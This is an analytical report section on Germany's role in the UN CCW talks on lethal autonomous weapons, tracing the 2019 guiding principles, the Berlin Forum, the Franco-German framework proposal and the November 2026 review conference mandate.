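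Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross accepted part of this. A weapon that is unsupervised, unpredictable and unlimited in time and space would already be illegal, she argued, because people have to make the judgments that the law requires. But she said existing rules "do not provide all the answers", such as how much supervision is enough, how predictable a weapon must be or how long it may operate. She wanted states to agree on limits to a weapon's targets, tasks, area and duration of operation, and on people's ability to supervise it and intervene. Chang, too, thought the existing law needed spelling out, and wanted the expert group to work out what it requires in particular situations. They differed over whether states should have to accept new limits.

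Wall next argued that form must follow function, meaning that states should agree on the content before choosing between a treaty and a declaration. Under the consensus rule, a single government could use this reasonable-sounding argument to put off the choice indefinitely. The argument also counted against Germany, which had chosen a declaration as its first step while states still disagreed about what human control meant.

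Walker objected to the comparison with landmines and cluster munitions. He said those weapons had an established pattern of harm, whereas autonomous weapons were "more conceptual", so a treaty would apply "prohibitions to a concept". Geyer and Acheson replied that companies and armed forces were already developing autonomous weapons, and that acting now was meant to prevent the harm. Walker's description also fits poorly with the American case, in which Chang cited ship defences and homing missiles with autonomous functions that armed forces had used for decades.

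In 1995 the CCW's members set a precedent for banning a weapon before it had spread, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. Docherty and her colleagues later wrote, in the International Human Rights Clinic's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, that no single agreement offers a complete model but that existing law provides "ample precedent" for the parts of a treaty. The laser ban is weaker evidence that states will give up something they value highly. Blinding lasers were one narrow type of weapon, while Chang thought autonomy could be "game-changing", and combat aircraft, warships and missiles already depended on the underlying technology.

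The Americans also argued that autonomy could save civilians, and Chang gave three examples. A robot that scouts ahead of a patrol reduces soldiers' need to shoot at once in self-defence. Sensors that trace incoming fire make soldiers less likely to fire back at the wrong place. An automatic gun that destroys incoming rockets gives a commander time to consider a response. These benefits are real, but they come from reconnaissance and defence, and the campaign's treaty would allow most such systems. The examples are not evidence that a machine can safely look for human targets in a town.

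In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, added an objection that is harder to answer when he asked how anyone would verify a ban. He argued that inspectors would have to read the source code of the most advanced weapons, which no government would hand over, and that the owner could change the code the day after the inspection. In his view, a ban without verification would bind scrupulous governments and leave Russia and China free to cheat or stay out. He noted that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons despite a treaty with inspectors. Docherty's outline called for verification measures but did not explain how they would work.

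Ford's own proposal was that states carefully review their weapons before deploying them, but that too relies on trust, because outsiders cannot check a secret review. He also suggested that human judgment during design may matter more than control at the moment of firing. The Red Cross had already rejected relying on design alone, because whoever launches an attack must judge the circumstances at the time.

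### Analysts' doubts about the German approach

*German Leadership in Arms Control*, a June 2019 paper by Mölling and Schütz for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), argued that Germany was trying to control the wrong things because its thinking still centred on equipment. The German foreign ministry had funded the research. The main European treaty on conventional forces, from 1990, had limited five types of equipment, including tanks and combat aircraft. Since then, armed forces had become networks of sensors, command posts and weapons. A fighter jet's value now depends on tanker aircraft, electronic jamming and often allied forces, so counting jets reveals much less than it used to. Mölling and Schütz feared that Maas's initiative would fail if it tried to fit new technology into this old approach. They wanted Germany to agree on a policy with its NATO and EU allies first, and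 to support deterrence as much as arms control.

They did not discuss autonomous weapons, and their criticism applies better to missiles. A rule requiring human control governs how people use weapons and sets no limit on numbers. But networks complicate that rule too. Chang mentioned radars that locate enemy artillery and can direct fire back at it. Such a radar is not a weapon, so a rule that covered only weapons could miss the machine that finds the target. Schoernig and Sauer, in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a course text updated in December 2025, recommend looking at which functions pass from people to machines rather than treating autonomous weapons as a category. They also remark, six years after a conference on "Rethinking Arms Control", that "so far no one has had the revolutionary idea of rethinking arms control" for new technologies.

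Meier (2020), in *Yes, we can?*, was more favourable, citing the German project as one sign that Europeans were developing their own answers while Russia and the United States turned away from arms control. But he thought Europe's work to identify those behind chemical attacks was more important, and he warned that European initiatives were often improvised. Meier worked at IFSH, which ran a workshop at the November 2020 conference.

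Project Ploughshares thought arms control could not adapt without the great powers' support, which seemed to be lacking for the time being. The "chasm" it had seen at that conference was a bigger problem for Germany than for campaigners who were ready to write a treaty without those powers, because Germany had proposed a weaker text to win the powers over.

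## What the conferences contributed to the Geneva talks

Germany influenced the Geneva talks mostly through joint proposals with France, papers submitted to the expert group and the Berlin Forum of April 2020. The effect of the two "Capturing Technology" conferences is much harder to find. Neither the guiding principles nor the later Franco-German proposal mentions the conferences, and France and Germany had put forward their main ideas before the first one opened.

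### The guiding principles, 2019

The expert group's first session after the Berlin conference began on 25 March 2019. Acheson (2019) reports in *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW* that Russia delayed the start by 45 minutes because it thought the programme gave too much time to human control, and that the chair finally cut some of that time. According to the same report, most governments agreed that people must control how a weapon selects and attacks targets. Russia and Israel wanted each state to decide for itself what form that control should take. Australia appeared to think that careful design, testing and rules of engagement provided enough control. Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States had so far objected to every proposal for a next step, including the Franco-German declaration, and had not changed their positions since the conference.

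The group had seven days of meetings for the year, three fewer than before. Its chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal sessions, according to SIPRI. By the end of August the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW states endorsed in November. Five of them bear most directly on human control:

- **(a)** International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight wars, applies fully to autonomous weapons.
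- **(b)** People remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- **(c)** Interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms and come at various stages of a weapon's life. How much of it a weapon needs depends on such things as the setting and what the weapon can do.
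- **(d)** States must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".
- **(e)** A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.

The other six principles cover topics such as hacking, theft by terrorists, risk assessment and civilian uses of the technology. Principle (k) describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject.

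Ten of the eleven principles date from 2018. The expert group added only principle (c) in 2019, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) noted. If the first conference influenced the text at all, it was most likely here, since Maas had built his case on human control. But states had been discussing human control for years, and principle (c) does not contain the phrase. A government could read it as Australia read control in March, as a matter of testing the weapon thoroughly, setting its rules and leaving it to work. The evidence of German influence is better for the older principles, many of which the foreign ministry traced to the Franco-German draft of 2018. However, that is the ministry's own account of its success, and the work was done before the conference.

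In April 2020 the German Federal Foreign Office wrongly described the result as agreement on "binding guiding principles". The group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and meant them to guide its own work. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) explains that the group left open whether a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law should follow. Some of the principles restate duties that states already have. The legal review in principle (e), for example, is compulsory for members of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the duty comes from that protocol. A day before his ministry published its description, Maas himself told the Berlin Forum, "We need binding international standards on LAWS" (*Video message by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas to the Berlin Forum*,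 2020), which suggests he did not think states had already agreed on any.

### The ministers' declaration in New York

France and Germany also sought support for the principles outside the CCW. On 26 September 2019, during the UN General Assembly, they and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons as part of the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group the two had launched that year. According to the German political foundation FES, about 40 countries championed the principles.

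In the declaration, the Alliance for Multilateralism asked states to promote the eleven principles worldwide, to elaborate and expand them, and to help the expert group develop an "effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework". The main text did not mention human control, and human responsibility appeared only in the attached principles. The ministers wrote that states must ground the production, use and transfer of future weapons in international law and "state-control". This differs from human control, because a government can have full control of its arsenal and still field a weapon that picks its own targets.

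Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* welcomed the declaration as the first time such a high-level group had acknowledged the threat, but called it unambitious and ambiguous. Some countries understood the word "framework" to mean guidelines that would leave international law unchanged, while others understood it to mean a new treaty. The criticism was fair, but the expert group had already used the term in August, and it was useful in Geneva because governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept it.

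The ministers may have contributed to a small change in the wording of the group's mandate. Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* reports that the group had agreed in 2019 to work on the "clarification, consideration [and development]" of the framework. Diplomats usually put square brackets around words they have not settled. The ministers called for "development" in September, and the group's mandate for 2020 and 2021 included it. The timing is consistent with a successful push by the Alliance, but most states in the talks already wanted more than clarification, so the word might have survived without the declaration.

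### The Berlin Forum, April 2020

The Berlin Forum was much more closely connected to the Geneva talks than either conference was. Germany organised it expressly to support the expert group's work that year, and the foreign ministry wanted to make the guiding principles more concrete and help states move towards a common framework. The ministry counted 63 participating countries, while Human Rights Watch counted more than 70. Geyer and Acheson reported over 300 registrations from 70 countries, though some registrants may not have attended.

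Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who was then due to chair the expert group, explained his plans at the opening. He had asked governments to write commentaries on how they applied the eleven principles at home, so that he could look for common ground. He hoped to begin a final document in 2020 and have states adopt it in 2021. Speaking for himself, he suggested that the group concentrate on keeping people in control of lethal force and set aside technical discussions of weapons.

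The first of the three sessions dealt with the human role in the use of force. Florian Keisinger of Airbus spoke about the Future Combat Air System, a planned European combat aircraft system that the company expected to be ready around 2040. The engineers had to make it "technologically superior" and keep it fully under human control. As a partner in the project, Germany had its own interest in a definition of control that advanced weapons could meet. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, speaking in a personal capacity, recommended that governments write directives for such weapons and exchange them.

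The second session covered the guiding principles. All the speakers considered principle (c) the most important. Belgium's Murielle Marchand wanted states to "unpack" the existing principles before adding more. France's Mikaël Griffon agreed and said any decision to use force must trace back to a human intention.

Pamela Moraga of Chile objected to applying the principles nationally. She called them the "minimum common denominators" that states had agreed on after years of talks. She argued that they were meant to guide the group, and that governments putting them into practice nationally would be treating a starting point as a finished set of norms. She also feared that the debate would favour states developing autonomous weapons, which would have the most national practice to report, over states that wanted to prohibit them. Her objection went against the plans of both Kārkliņš and the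 hosts. The German ministry described the principles as "binding" that same week, which suggests she had reason to worry.

In the third session, American and British officials and the campaign's Bonnie Docherty presented opposing views on new law. Anja Dahlmann closed the session on behalf of iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons. She described control as a process that runs through a weapon's design and use, so a person need not steer the weapon directly. She said a treaty could provide for checks at several points in the weapon's life, but she saw the same problem as Ford with later software changes. The German foreign ministry funded iPRAW to assist the Geneva discussions, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*.

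Germany then took the Forum's results to Geneva. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a German working paper on the Forum, CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.2, dated 25 June 2020. Germany's own commentary on the principles is dated 24 June. Germany also signed a joint commentary with Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Brazil and Chile wanted a treaty and Australia did not, so the joint commentary fit Germany's stated aim of finding language that both camps could sign.

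In 2020 the group received 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations. Kārkliņš wrote a paper on what they had in common. States agreed that the principles apply throughout a weapon's life, that the type and extent of human control needed more work, and that the CCW was still the right place for that work. They also described control as a process rather than a single action, as Dahlmann had in Berlin. This is the clearest case of an idea from the Forum recurring in a later Geneva text. But principles (b) and (c) already referred to a weapon's whole life cycle, and with so many contributors, nobody can credit the idea to Germany alone.

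When the expert group met that September, Germany and other states suggested limits on targets, place and time like those Kathleen Lawand had proposed at the Forum. German diplomats also wanted states to consider the accountability of a weapon's designers. Along with Ireland, they argued that lethality should not be part of the definition. They said a weapon's lethality depends on how people use it, and the United States agreed.

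Russia stayed away from the September session, having argued for postponing the talks until everyone could meet in person. Bruun thought Russia in particular may have exploited the dispute over formats to stall the process. The session planned for November did not take place because of health restrictions in Geneva, so the expert group could not meet in the month of the second "Capturing Technology" conference. The group's 2021 sessions did not begin until August.

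### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The group was supposed to present recommendations to the CCW's review conference in December 2021, but it could not agree on a report. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists four options still under consideration: a treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no new legal measures. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration three years earlier, and states had discussed basing such a declaration on the guiding principles.

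By then the two governments had made a more detailed proposal. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), dated 27 September, proposed that states commit themselves not to develop, acquire or use lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". States could have other lethal weapons with autonomous functions only if people understood how the weapon works, monitored its reliability, set its mission and judged whether an attack is legal. The mission would have to specify the objective, the type of target and limits in time and space.

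The soldier with the radar-hunting drone could meet these conditions by setting the target type, place and time, and the drone would remain within the chain of command. The outline thus favoured the narrow ban, largely settling a question that Maas had left open in 2019. Few armed forces would want a weapon outside the chain of command, so states would give up little by renouncing it. The conditions on all other weapons would matter far more in practice, but they included exceptions. For example, operators would need to be able to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible".

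The outline clearly drew on earlier German work. France and Germany cited nine of the eleven guiding principles by letter and repeated their own 2017 proposal for a committee of technical experts. They asked for "appropriate/sufficient" human control, whereas Maas had said "effective". Docherty's 2019 proposal had the same two-part structure but a wider ban, and she wanted the rules in a treaty, while France and Germany did not specify a legal form.

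In early 2023, FES's *Laws for LAWS* found that a broad range of countries wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow human control and to regulate the others. Germany had helped make this a mainstream position, along with campaigners and the Red Cross.

The setting of the debate was also changing. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and in 2024 the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026. Germany was cautious about this shift. In its *Working Paper* (2024), submitted to the CCW states that November, Germany congratulated Austria on the broad support for that year's resolution and thanked it for stressing the expert group's central role. Germany still wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate others, and considered the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task. It also saw broad agreement on human control, "whatever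 language countries choose" to describe it.

That last judgement was too optimistic. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible instrument, but negotiators weakened the text in the final round of drafting. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, blames American and Russian delegates in particular. The negotiators removed an explicit reference to human rights and the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or deleted passages on how to apply existing law, such as when a state must review a weapon again after a software update. They removed a reference to ethical standards too, although in 2019 the same group had affirmed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work. Germany's approach assumed that states could agree on soft language first and build on it, but in this case they did not keep even the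 soft language.

### The review conference, November 2026

The group's mandate was about to expire, and the CCW's seventh review conference had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Five of them had signed the joint commentary with Germany in 2020. Germany did not join their proposal, but Rohrbach still counts it among the supporters of binding rules.

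On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of that size is not enough to adopt a protocol there.

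The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Reuters report *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and on the last night diplomats spent hours on a few words.

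One of these words was "negotiate". Some countries would not accept it, so the conference settled on "elaborate", its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States now have two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes this phrase from the mandate and adds that the instrument might not carry any legal obligations. Schialer's draft had provided for a protocol, which would have bound the states that joined it. Under the final wording, a political declaration of the kind France and Germany proposed in 2018 would also qualify.

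The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaign Stop Killer Robots said states had adopted a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a treaty. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That judgment seems about right, because the United States and Russia have agreed to work on a text, which is more than they would accept in 2019, but can still veto every line of it. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW, but Germany has resisted such talks since the first Berlin conference.
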